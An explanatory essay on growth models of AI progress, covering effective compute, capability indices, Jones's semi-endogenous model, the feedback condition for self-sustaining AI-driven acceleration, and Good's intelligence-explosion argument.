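# Telling outside hardware growth apart from AI-driven acceleration in models of AI progress

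## The two explanations and the terms needed to compare them

Artificial intelligence improves partly because the leading companies buy more chips and hire more researchers each year, and partly because the researchers find better training methods and better data. AI systems now do some of that research, especially the programming, so a better system can help build an even better one. Economists study this loop with growth models that they first wrote to explain technical progress in general. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why this might not happen, either because ideas may become harder to find as the easy ones run out or because the loop may run short of something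 that AI cannot supply.

Suppose that an index of AI capability has risen by ten points a year for several years and then starts to rise by twenty. The developers may have bought more chips or hired more people for reasons unrelated to what their models could do, or the models may have become useful enough to speed up the researchers. Either change could produce the same rise in the index, and both may have happened at once. METR, an independent evaluator, reported a similar acceleration at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), put the pace of improvement there at roughly twice its earlier level.

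How long the faster pace lasts depends on its cause. Chip purchases cannot grow at their present rate forever, and Cunningham and colleagues name electric power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits. If outside inputs produced the faster pace, it should fall back when their growth slows. If AI's help produced it, the pace may last longer, and with a strong enough feedback loop it would keep rising even without any growth in chips. Some safety rules also depend on the cause. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, a doubled rate of progress crosses the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" only if it is plausible that automated research, rather than extra compute or staff, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

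### Compute, efficiency and effective compute

"Compute" means computing power, or the amount of calculation a task uses. An AI developer divides its chips among several uses. Training compute goes into producing a model. Experiment compute goes into testing research ideas before a main training run. Inference compute runs a finished model, whether for paying customers or for the developer's own researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, a total that also includes experiments. A company that doubles its stock of chips may train a larger model, run twice as many experiments, or set more copies of its existing models to work on research, and each choice affects progress in a different way.

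Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute, A has tripled. Growth in A is called software progress. Cunningham and colleagues use one simple measure of it, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 per year.

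Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains the next step with a graph. Put training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical one, and draw the rising line that shows how capability grows as compute does. A better algorithm or a cleaner set of training data shifts the line to the left, since the same capability now takes less compute. It follows that the old amount of compute now yields a higher capability, one that the old method could have reached only with a larger budget. Effective compute is the size of that larger budget:

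effective compute = algorithmic efficiency (A) × training compute (T)

Because the two factors multiply, their logarithms add, and so do their growth rates:

growth of effective compute = growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency

Anthropic's policy gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9×. In natural logarithms, each tripling contributes 1.10, for a sum of 2.20. A developer that doubles its rate of progress fits two such years into one, so the sum becomes 4.39 and effective compute grows 81×. Doubling the yearly growth factor to 18× would make progress only about a third faster than the baseline.

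Several combinations of growth in training compute and efficiency give 81×. Training compute might grow 27× while efficiency grows its usual 3×, or both might grow 9×. If training compute keeps tripling, efficiency has to grow 27×, which means software progress at three times its old rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, applies this reasoning to Anthropic and estimates a factor of perhaps 2.5 to 3.

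The speed-up of the researchers must be larger still, because software progress also depends on other inputs, such as compute for testing ideas. The labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the useful work of researchers. The progress speed-up is the factor by which the rate of capability improvement rises, and it is usually much smaller. The earlier wording of Anthropic's threshold could be read as referring to either. After readers noted that the language could be clearer, Anthropic (2026) revised it in April to specify doubled progress in capabilities rather than doubled productivity.

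The identity has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every model size, so the old and new lines in Ho's graph must be parallel. If they are not, A depends on T, and the two cannot be cleanly separated. Second, nobody observes A directly. Researchers usually infer it as the part of the improvement that growth in training compute does not explain, much as economists infer productivity growth from the output that labour and capital do not account for. Better data therefore counts as software progress. If an outside analyst underestimates the compute used in a company's latest training run, the missing compute is also counted as algorithmic efficiency. Developers have disclosed little about their training runs since 2024, and such guesses are common.

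### What the capability measures record

Effective compute describes the inputs to a model, so researchers use tests to measure its capabilities. The usual tests soon become too easy to measure further progress. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports that the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 1% on a set of mock math competition problems. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 87%, which leaves little room for later models to score higher.

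The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, joins many such tests into one scale. Its method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but a model needs to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The same improvement therefore looks gradual on WeirdML and abrupt on ARC-AGI, which is a good reason not to judge the speed of progress from any single test. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together,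 then scales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because those anchors are arbitrary, Epoch AI explains, a rate in points per year means nothing by itself, but a change in the rate does indicate faster or slower progress. Anthropic computes an internal version of the index, the AECI, and METR's published estimate is based on it.

METR's own measure, the time horizon, has a more concrete unit. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A model with a time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert four hours, though the model itself may finish much sooner. The individual figures are rough, and the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes their widening error margins and advises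 readers to focus on the trend.

Both measures usually appear as straight lines, and a straight line on either one means exponential growth. The time horizon is plotted on a logarithmic axis, so equal steps up the chart can stand for successive doublings, such as one, two, four and eight hours. The ECI has an ordinary axis, but its points behave like logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues find that a model gains roughly 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or about 15 points for ten times the compute. Epoch AI doesn't use information about compute to build the index, so this relationship is an empirical finding rather than a product of the method. If efficiency affects capability just as compute does, a rise of 10 ECI points a year corresponds to effective compute growing about 4.7× a year, and a rise of 20 points to about 22×. The two measures also roughly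 agree with each other. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon. That ratio may change, though. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* observes that time horizons have historically grown more slowly than effective compute, and considers whether the gap has recently narrowed.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises a more basic objection, that no measure of AI capability, including the ECI, has equal intervals as a thermometer does. Any claim of acceleration, such as that the pace of progress doubled, compares a slope lower on the scale with one higher up. This works only if a point at 155 represents as much improvement as a point at 135. Epoch AI says that in theory it does, but the theory is the formula above, and the evidence from training compute that might confirm it is thin for the recent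 models whose pace is in question.

### "Exogenous" and "endogenous"

Economists call a variable exogenous if their model takes its growth as given, and endogenous if the model explains its growth through other variables. The terms describe a variable's role in a model, so the same chips can be exogenous in one model and endogenous in another.

Cunningham and colleagues treat chips as both exogenous and endogenous in a single paper. Their baseline model holds compute fixed to isolate the loop in which better algorithms make better AI, which finds better algorithms. In a later version, more capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips, which make AI more capable. The chips are the same in both versions, but the later one includes more of the world. Software progress can also be modelled either way. In one of his earlier papers, Ho modelled it as exponential growth that depended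 only on time, which makes it exogenous. In the models economists use to study self-improvement, it is endogenous because the work of researchers and AI systems produces it.

Outside inputs and AI's help can each raise both terms of the growth identity, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so neither term isolates one explanation. A company that raises money from investors and spends it on experiments will see its algorithmic efficiency grow faster, even if AI contributed nothing. A company whose models sell well may spend the income on a larger training run, and the growth of its training compute is then partly a result of better AI. So if an evaluator shows that training compute grew no faster than before, this rules out one outside cause of an acceleration but leaves at least two others, more experiment compute and more staff.

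### Three kinds of speed-up

People use "acceleration" to describe at least three different patterns of progress. The table below gives made-up values for a capability index that gained 10 points a year until something changed after year 1.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| One-time jump | 100 | 110 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
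| Lasting faster rate | 100 | 110 | 130 | 150 | 170 | 190 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 100 | 110 | 130 | 160 | 200 | 250 |

After a one-time jump, the index stays 10 points above its old path and climbs at its old speed. A single unusually large training run could cause this, and so could an AI system that removed some waste from the developer's software. The gains from removing waste are limited, because a program that already uses half of what a chip can deliver can at most double its speed.

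If the faster rate lasts, the index gains 20 points every year. On the conversion given earlier, effective compute goes from growing 4.7× a year to 22× a year. This is a very large change, but the growth rate does not keep rising after that.

In the last row, the yearly gain rises from 10 points to 20, 30, 40 and 50, and by the fifth year effective compute is growing more than 2,000× a year. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining only if the growth rate rises as the technology improves while all exogenous inputs stay fixed. The numbers alone cannot establish this, because a developer that bought chips at an ever faster rate could produce the same six readings without any such feedback loop. Full automation of research is a separate condition, under which progress might still slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough. An intelligence explosion, in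 their strict sense, is more extreme than anything in the table, since it requires capabilities to reach infinity in a finite time.

In year 2, all three altered paths are at 130. Someone observing the index knows that it gained 20 points instead of 10 but can't tell which path it is on. In this example, which has no noise and constant outside inputs, one more year of readings is enough to tell the paths apart.

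A self-sustaining acceleration may also end. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of building a model than with others, and they describe "growth spurts" that last until the parts AI helps less with limit further progress. For example, if training a model takes two steps of equal cost and AI can improve only one of them, even reducing that step's cost to zero would only halve the total.

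## How steady outside inputs produce steady progress

A technology can improve exponentially for decades without contributing anything to its own improvement, if people put steadily more effort into research. Jones (1995) proposed the economic model that explains why, because earlier theories implied that growth would speed up as countries employed more researchers, and in the industrialised countries it had not. Cunningham and colleagues start from the same model to study AI, but replace an economy's productivity with algorithmic efficiency.

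### The law of motion

The model rests on one equation, which economists call a law of motion because it gives the speed at which a quantity changes:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the stock of ideas, measured by what the ideas achieve. For an economy that means productivity, and for AI it means algorithmic efficiency. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how much A rises per unit of time. E is research effort. In this section it consists of human researchers, whose number grows for reasons outside the model.

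The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger team speeds up progress at a given moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but makes it only about 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5, perhaps because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

The meaning of β (beta) is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

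As A rises, the same team produces a smaller percentage gain, and β sets how much smaller. With β at 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate, so the team adds the same absolute amount every year. A might go from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4, growing by 100%, then 50%, then 33%. With β at 2, each doubling cuts the growth rate to a quarter.

*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) explains that when β is positive but below 1, past discoveries still help researchers make new ones, but not enough to keep percentage growth constant. Absolute gains become harder only when β exceeds 1.

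### Why growth settles at a constant rate

Write g_A for the growth rate of A and g_E for the growth rate of E. Taking logarithms of the last equation gives:

ln g_A = λ ln E − β ln A

The logarithm of a quantity changes over time at that quantity's growth rate, so:

growth rate of g_A = λ g_E − β g_A

Now let research effort grow at a constant rate. If g_A is high, the second term outweighs the first and g_A falls. If g_A is low, it rises. It stops changing only when the two terms are equal:

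g_A = (λ/β) × g_E = r × g_E

This is the steady state, and r is the returns to research. If research effort is permanently one percent higher than it would have been, A is eventually r percent higher. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that, in the steady state, r also equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort, which gives a rough way to estimate r from data.

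Suppose research effort grows 20% a year, compounded continuously. With r at 0.5, A's growth settles at 10% a year, and A doubles about every seven years. With r at 1.5, growth settles at 30% a year, and A doubles every 2.3 years. Both paths are exponential. An r above 1 does not make progress accelerate here, because a higher A brings no extra research effort unless AI does some of the research.

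The value of r differs widely between fields. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cites about 0.32 for the US economy, while its central estimates for several kinds of software range from 0.8 to somewhat above 1.

### Extra researchers and faster hiring

A developer can add research effort by hiring many people at once or by hiring faster from then on. The table shows how fast A grows in each case, and also if the developer stops expanding its staff. In all three cases, staff had been growing 20% a year, λ is 1 and β is 2, so r is 0.5 and A had been growing 10% a year.

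| Years after the change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff doubles once, then grows 20% a year again | 20.0% | 16.9% | 15.0% | 12.3% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| Staff growth doubles to 40% a year | 10.0% | 12.0% | 13.8% | 17.6% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| Staff stops growing | 10.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 2.0% |

Doubling the staff once doubles the pace of progress immediately, but half of the extra pace is gone after two years because the larger team soon makes the easier discoveries and the remaining ones take more work. A still ends up permanently about 41% higher than it would otherwise have been (a factor of 2 to the power r). Faster hiring has almost no effect at first but eventually doubles the pace permanently. In that case, the growth rate of A rises for a decade with no feedback from A to research.

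How long a one-off boost lasts depends on the field. Jones (2022) gives a formula for the time until growth has returned halfway to its steady rate g*, starting from a rate g₀:

half-life = ln((g₀ + g*) / g₀) / (β g*)

For an economy whose growth starts at 2% and settles at 1%, this is 14 years if β is 3 but 203 years if β is 0.2. In the second case, a temporary boost could easily look permanent. In the steady state, β g* equals λ g_E, so growth returns to normal sooner in a field where research effort grows quickly, as it has in AI.

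### Between Solow and Romer

Before Jones, economists treated technical progress in two main ways. Robert Solow's growth model, from the 1950s, takes it as given, so A rises by a fixed percentage a year whatever anyone does. Erdil and colleagues note that Jones's equation reduces to this case when λ and β are both zero.

In Paul Romer's 1990 model, progress comes from research that companies pay for. Unlike a machine, an idea can be used by any number of people at once, so one discovery can raise everyone's productivity. Romer also assumed that researchers' productivity is proportional to the number of past discoveries. In Jones's notation, β is 0 and λ is 1, so the growth rate of A is proportional to the number of researchers. A fixed number of researchers can therefore sustain exponential growth forever. A government that permanently doubled that number, for example through subsidies, would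 permanently double the growth rate.

The difficulty comes when the number of researchers keeps rising. Jones (1998) shows in *Growth* that the growth rate of A must then itself grow exponentially. If research staff grew 20% a year, that rate would double every three and a half years.

*Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (Ha and Howitt, 2006) reports that the number of US research scientists and engineers had grown more than fivefold since the early 1950s, with no increase in the growth of productivity or output per person. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) argues that if a variable permanently raises growth, a lasting change in that variable should produce a lasting change in growth, unless something else offsets it. US growth has been stable enough that a straight line through the logarithm of income per person from 1880 to 1929 predicts the 1987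 level to within about 5%.

Jones kept Romer's account of ideas but let β exceed zero. In his model, research still causes growth, but a larger research budget raises the growth rate only temporarily. Growth lasts only if the number of researchers keeps growing, which for a whole economy ultimately depends on population growth, and the model takes population growth as given. Economists call this kind of growth semi-endogenous.

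### The research effort behind Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows about 35% a year. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; final version 2020) measured how much research this growth required between 1971 and 2014.

Bloom and colleagues collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment. Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba also researched other things, so they used patent records to estimate how much of those firms' spending went to semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of college-educated men, which converts dollars into the number of researchers the money could have hired. Less able researchers usually earn less, so they count for less in this measure.

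Research effort rose 18-fold over the period, while chip density kept growing at about 35% a year. Under Romer's equation, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold. Instead, growth per researcher fell by 6.8% a year, halving roughly every ten years. The 18-fold figure depends on which spending is counted, and other reasonable choices give increases from 8-fold to 26-fold.

A rise of this kind could be an illusion if the data missed firms that mattered in 1971. Intel's research grew about 350-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so Bloom and colleagues also included older firms, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. Help from other fields, such as a discovery in materials science, would bias the result in the opposite direction by making chip researchers look more productive.

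Growth per researcher fell about 7% a year while density grew 35% a year, so if λ is 1, β is 7/35, or 0.2, and r is 5. Research effort growing 7% a year was enough to sustain 35% annual growth in density. These numbers don't independently test the steady-state formula, because β comes from the same figures. β is about 3 for the US economy and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields, so ideas for better chips were not running out unusually fast. Growth per researcher fell steeply because companies kept adding researchers, who worked through the available improvements more quickly.

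### Whether ideas really became harder to find

Research effort can also outpace growth even if Romer's equation holds for each product. As an economy grows, companies offer more products and spread their researchers across them. If the numbers of products and researchers both double, each product has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate.

Ha and Howitt defend this view with US data. If they are right, steady growth requires only that a country spend a steady share of its income on research. The US share stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% from 1957 to 2000. Meanwhile, the growth rate of the research workforce fell to less than a third of its level in the early 1950s. Jones's model implies that productivity growth should eventually have slowed too, but it had not by 2000.

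Bloom and colleagues designed their study to answer this objection. Transistor density measures progress in a single product line, so a growing variety of products cannot explain why each doubling took more research. They found the same pattern in other narrow fields. They summarise 21 series covering chips, crops, medicine and individual firms, and research productivity rises in only one of them, one of the two cotton series. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the listed companies in their data.

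The product-line theory also depends on a coincidence, because the number of products must grow exactly in proportion to the population (Jones 1998). If it grows more slowly, each product gains researchers and growth speeds up, as in Romer's model. If it grows faster, research on each product thins out until only population growth can sustain economic growth. The slowdown that Ha and Howitt did not find may also have arrived since. Jones (2022) reports slower US growth from about 2003, though this could have other causes. Bloom and colleagues consider it unlikely but possible that all the additional researchers went into improving existing products, while a constant number went on inventing new ones as productively as ever.

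In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) matched patents to US firms and found that patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017. The link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken, but the part of growth that patents do not explain declined. Patents capture only some ideas, and the finding has little bearing on Moore's law, where Bloom and colleagues counted transistors. It matters more for the wider economy. If regulation or weaker competition held growth back, then attributing the whole shortfall to ideas getting harder to find makes estimates of β too high and estimates of r too low.

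### An exponential without AI feedback

Consider an AI developer whose systems contribute nothing to research. If its training compute grows at a steady rate g_T and its research effort at a steady rate g_E, then after a period of adjustment:

growth of effective compute = g_T + r × g_E

Both terms are constant, so effective compute grows exponentially and an index such as the ECI rises in a straight line. The model predicts an unbroken exponential when there is no AI feedback.

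How much outside input this takes depends heavily on r. In the normal year that Anthropic's policy describes, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple. To keep efficiency tripling, research effort must roughly double every year if r is 1.5 and grow ninefold every year if r is 0.5. No company could sustain ninefold growth for long by hiring.

Even long-lasting exponential growth may depend on inputs that cannot keep growing. Income per person in the United States has grown about 2% a year since 1950, but Jones (2022) attributes only 0.3 percentage points of this to population growth, the one source that can continue indefinitely in the model. A rising share of people in research contributed another 0.7 points and longer schooling 0.5. Neither can rise forever, since not everyone can be a researcher and people can spend only so many years in school. An AI developer that expands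 by hiring researchers away from other fields faces a similar limit. Its progress may look steady until the supply of new researchers slows, and the growth rate of A would begin to fall only then, as in the last row of the table.

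## When faster AI research feeds on itself

A better algorithm does not give a developer any more human researchers, but it can give the developer more AI research, because the same chips can then run more copies of a model or a more capable one. Jones's model can include this if research effort becomes a mixture of human and AI work:

E = L^(1−α) × (AK)^α

L is the work of human researchers, which is still set outside the model. K is the compute that runs AI researchers, and AK is the work they do, measured in human-researcher equivalents. The automation share α is the weight of AI work in research effort, so a 1% increase in AI work raises research effort by α%. It ranges from 0, where people do all the research, to 1, where AI does.

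### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Putting this mixture into the law of motion and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = L^(λ(1−α)) × K^(λα) × A^(λα−β)

Hold L and K fixed, so that only the last factor can change. Its exponent combines two opposing effects. A higher A yields more AI work, which raises the growth rate with strength λα. It also leaves harder problems for the next round, which lowers the growth rate with strength β. Growth therefore speeds up as A rises only if λα exceeds β. Since r is λ/β, the condition is:

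αr > 1

The product αr is the feedback gain. Suppose a developer permanently hires enough people to raise research effort by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency eventually rises by r%, AI work rises by the same amount, and this adds another αr% to research effort. With a gain of 0.5, research effort rises by 1%, then another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the total increase approaches 2%. With a gain above 1, each round adds more than the one before, and the total grows without limit.

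If r is 1.5, the gain passes 1 once α exceeds two thirds, so acceleration can become self-sustaining while people still do part of the work. If r is 0.8, the gain stays below 1 even when AI does all the work.

### Amplification below the threshold

Now let L and K grow at steady rates g_L and g_K. As long as αr is below 1, growth in A settles at:

g_A = r × [(1−α)g_L + αg_K] / (1−αr)

The numerator is the growth that the outside inputs would produce without feedback, and dividing by 1−αr adds the growth from all later rounds of the loop. If the outside inputs do not grow, the numerator is zero and so is long-run growth.

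If r = 0.8, α = 1 and K grows at a continuous rate of 0.5 a year, the formula gives a growth rate of 0.4/0.2 = 2.0, so algorithmic efficiency grows about 7.4× a year. If people did all the research and their number grew at the same rate as K, the growth rate would be 0.4, or about 1.5× a year. The loop makes software progress five times as fast, but it cannot sustain that progress without growth in K.

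If the outside inputs then stop growing and β equals 1, the growth rate of A halves within 2.5 years in both cases, from 2.0 to 1.0 with AI researchers and from 0.4 to 0.2 with human ones. After ten years the rates are 0.4 and 0.08. A still grows five times as fast with AI researchers, but its growth slows by the same proportion in both cases. An evaluator could therefore correctly attribute most of a speed-up to AI's help but wrongly expect the speed-up to last after growth in chips stops.

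The automation share will probably change as AI improves. The table shows the long-run growth rate of A for different values of α, when r is 0.8 and human researchers and AI compute both grow at 0.5 a year.

| Automation share (α) | Feedback gain (αr) | Growth rate of A | Yearly growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.5× |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.6× |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 1.9× |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 2.7× |
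| 1 | 0.8 | 2.00 | 7.4× |

If a developer moves down this table over several years, its progress accelerates even though its outside inputs grow no faster than before. The last quarter of automation adds more to the growth rate than the first three quarters combined. But the gain never reaches 1, and the acceleration ends soon after α stops rising.

Automation also raises research effort directly if AI can supply far more work than people can. When AK is a hundred times L, raising α by 0.1 multiplies research effort by 100^0.1, or about 1.6, even without better algorithms. Progress can therefore accelerate for a while with a fixed staff and stock of chips, but this source of growth runs out because α cannot exceed 1.

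A temporary burst may still be very large. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a developer that has just automated all its research and now doubles its software's performance in a month. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. The five doublings together improve the software about 30-fold in a little under a year, even though progress slows throughout.

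### Good's argument for an explosion

I. J. Good's argument of 1965 has no equations in it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes the central passage, which one can set out as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
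4. Each new machine could design a better one in turn, and the improvements would not become so small or so slow that the process fades.
5. Therefore an intelligence explosion would follow.

The first premise is a definition and the second is hard to dispute. Together they support the third. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine could design one better than itself. None of this implies that the improvement would be large or quick. Good did not state the fourth premise, though Ord notes that the argument implicitly relies on repeating the process. Diminishing returns are compatible with the first three premises but contradict the fourth.

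Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software runs twice as efficiently, so the same chips can hold two such researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the second and third doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the times are 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and continuing this pattern gives infinitely many doublings within eight months. In both cases, ideas get harder to find and every generation builds a better one. But the number of researchers doubles each time, so progress speeds up if the research needed for each doubling grows less than twofold and slows down if it grows more. Tripling corresponds to an r of about 0.63, and growth by half to an r of about 1.7.

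Premise 4 is therefore an empirical claim about αr. Someone could accept everything else Good wrote, including that machines will surpass people at research, and still expect progress to slow afterwards.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

Part of the research may remain hard to automate for a long time. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats AI as the latest step in at least two hundred years of automation. It starts from a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which production consists of many tasks, and people perform each task until a machine can do it. Output depends on labour and machines in the same way as E does above, with α reflecting the share and importance of the automated tasks. Income per person then grows at g/(1−α) in the long run, where g is the rate of outside technical progress. The denominator arises for the same reason as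 1−αr, because machines raise output and some of that output is used to make more machines.

Zeira's model implies that growth should have risen as automation spread, but US growth was fairly steady for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues explain this with William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly take up more of it. This happens when tasks are complements, so that plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Automating a task raises machines' share of the economy, but as machines become abundant, their output becomes cheap and their share falls again. In one case that Aghion and colleagues work out, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The economy approaches full automation, yet growth stays steady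 and machines earn well below 100% of income.

The same can happen in a research lab. If AI writes code at almost no cost but people must still choose the experiments, extra code adds little. The automation share α, which measures how much research effort responds to additional AI work, could then fall while AI becomes able to do more tasks. Aghion and colleagues conclude that such bottlenecks can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas.

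*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) shows that acceleration can become self-sustaining before AI can do every task, if the share of work left to people shrinks quickly enough. In the strictest case, research needs every task in a fixed proportion. If people must still do 10% of the work, they can concentrate on that tenth, and total research can reach at most ten times what they would achieve alone. Automating half of the remaining human work raises the limit to twenty times. The limit can keep rising forever, even if AI never takes over the last task.

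A higher limit helps only if AI does enough work to reach it. With a fixed stock of chips, each newly automated task takes computing power from the others. Tadepalli therefore derives two conditions. AI must take on new tasks fast enough to keep people from becoming the bottleneck, and it must do more work per chip on the tasks it already performs. Both improvements must outpace the rising difficulty of research, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. A developer that reports only the share of tasks it has automated gives evidence on just the first condition.

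### Adding up several loops

The condition αr > 1 assumes one particular formula for research effort. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general test from elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. They draw each influence as an arrow, with its elasticity as its strength, and follow every path by which algorithmic efficiency affects its own improvement. They multiply the elasticities along each path to get its strength, then add up the strengths of all the paths. With outside inputs fixed, growth accelerates if the total is above 1, remains exponential if it is exactly 1, and fades if it is below 1.

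In their baseline model there are two paths:

total elasticity = (effect of A on dA/dt) + (effect of A on capability) × (effect of capability on dA/dt)

The direct path reflects how earlier discoveries make new ones easier or harder. In the model at the start of this section, its elasticity is 1−β. The other path runs through AI's contribution to research, where 1% more efficiency brings 1% more AI work, which raises research effort by α% and the speed of discovery by αλ%. The two elasticities sum to 1−β+αλ, which exceeds 1 exactly when αr exceeds 1.

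The total elasticity and the feedback gain cross 1 at the same point but otherwise differ. With λ at 0.4, β at 0.5 and full automation, the gain is 0.8 and the total elasticity is 0.9. The long-run multiplier, 1/(1−αr), is 5. Mistaking the total elasticity for the gain would give a multiplier of 10.

The general test is practical because a researcher can apply it without knowing the whole formula by which people, chips and AI produce discoveries. However, the elasticities describe only present conditions and may change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loop is still below the threshold, though it appears to be getting stronger. Their method also extends to loops in which AI revenue pays for chips, but the calculation is then more complicated than a simple sum.

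### Narrow and broad capabilities

The loop needs AI to become better at improving AI, but it doesn't require progress in law, nursing or running a company. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad capabilities, which matter for the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities enter the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency.

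Better algorithms may improve broad capabilities by a diminishing amount. Suppose the total elasticity is 1.2, so that algorithmic efficiency accelerates, but each 1% rise in efficiency makes broad capabilities 0.3% less responsive to further efficiency gains. Cunningham and colleagues add this change to the total, which gives 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. The growth of broad capabilities then slows down while algorithmic efficiency keeps accelerating.

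This could happen if AI lacks good training data outside research. A program can check a proof or measure how fast code runs, so a model can practise on such problems with little human help. Feedback in many other kinds of work is slower or less certain. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, and expect the narrow group to include much of mathematics and programming as well as AI research. The division may not last, because a narrow system might discover, for example, a way for models to learn from much less data.

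A capability index made up mostly of mathematics and coding benchmarks could accelerate sharply while AI's usefulness in other areas improves at its old pace. An index made up mostly of other tasks might not show the early stages of a self-sustaining acceleration.

### Cheaper training and cheaper running

A measures how efficiently developers can train a model, but the number of AI researchers depends on how little compute it takes to run one. Using the product AK to represent that number assumes that A captures both. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) treats the two separately.

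If researchers halve the cost of running a model, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so AI work grows in proportion to efficiency, as the formula requires. If they instead halve the cost of training, the developer can use the savings to train a more capable model. The formula then holds only if the gain in capability is worth exactly as much as doubling the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues call this assumption potentially questionable.

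The assumption could easily be too pessimistic. Tadepalli points out that a model that adds up researchers in this way implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If no number of weaker researchers can replace an exceptional one, more capable models are worth more than the formula allows. But the assumption could also be too optimistic, because a more capable model may need more computing power to run, so fewer copies could run on the same chips. Existing estimates of r for AI research measure training efficiency, and Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows how similar the returns are for running efficiency.

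Ord points out that if A measures only how efficiently a model runs, the equations describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with no increase in the intelligence of individual AI researchers. Ord regards this as a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

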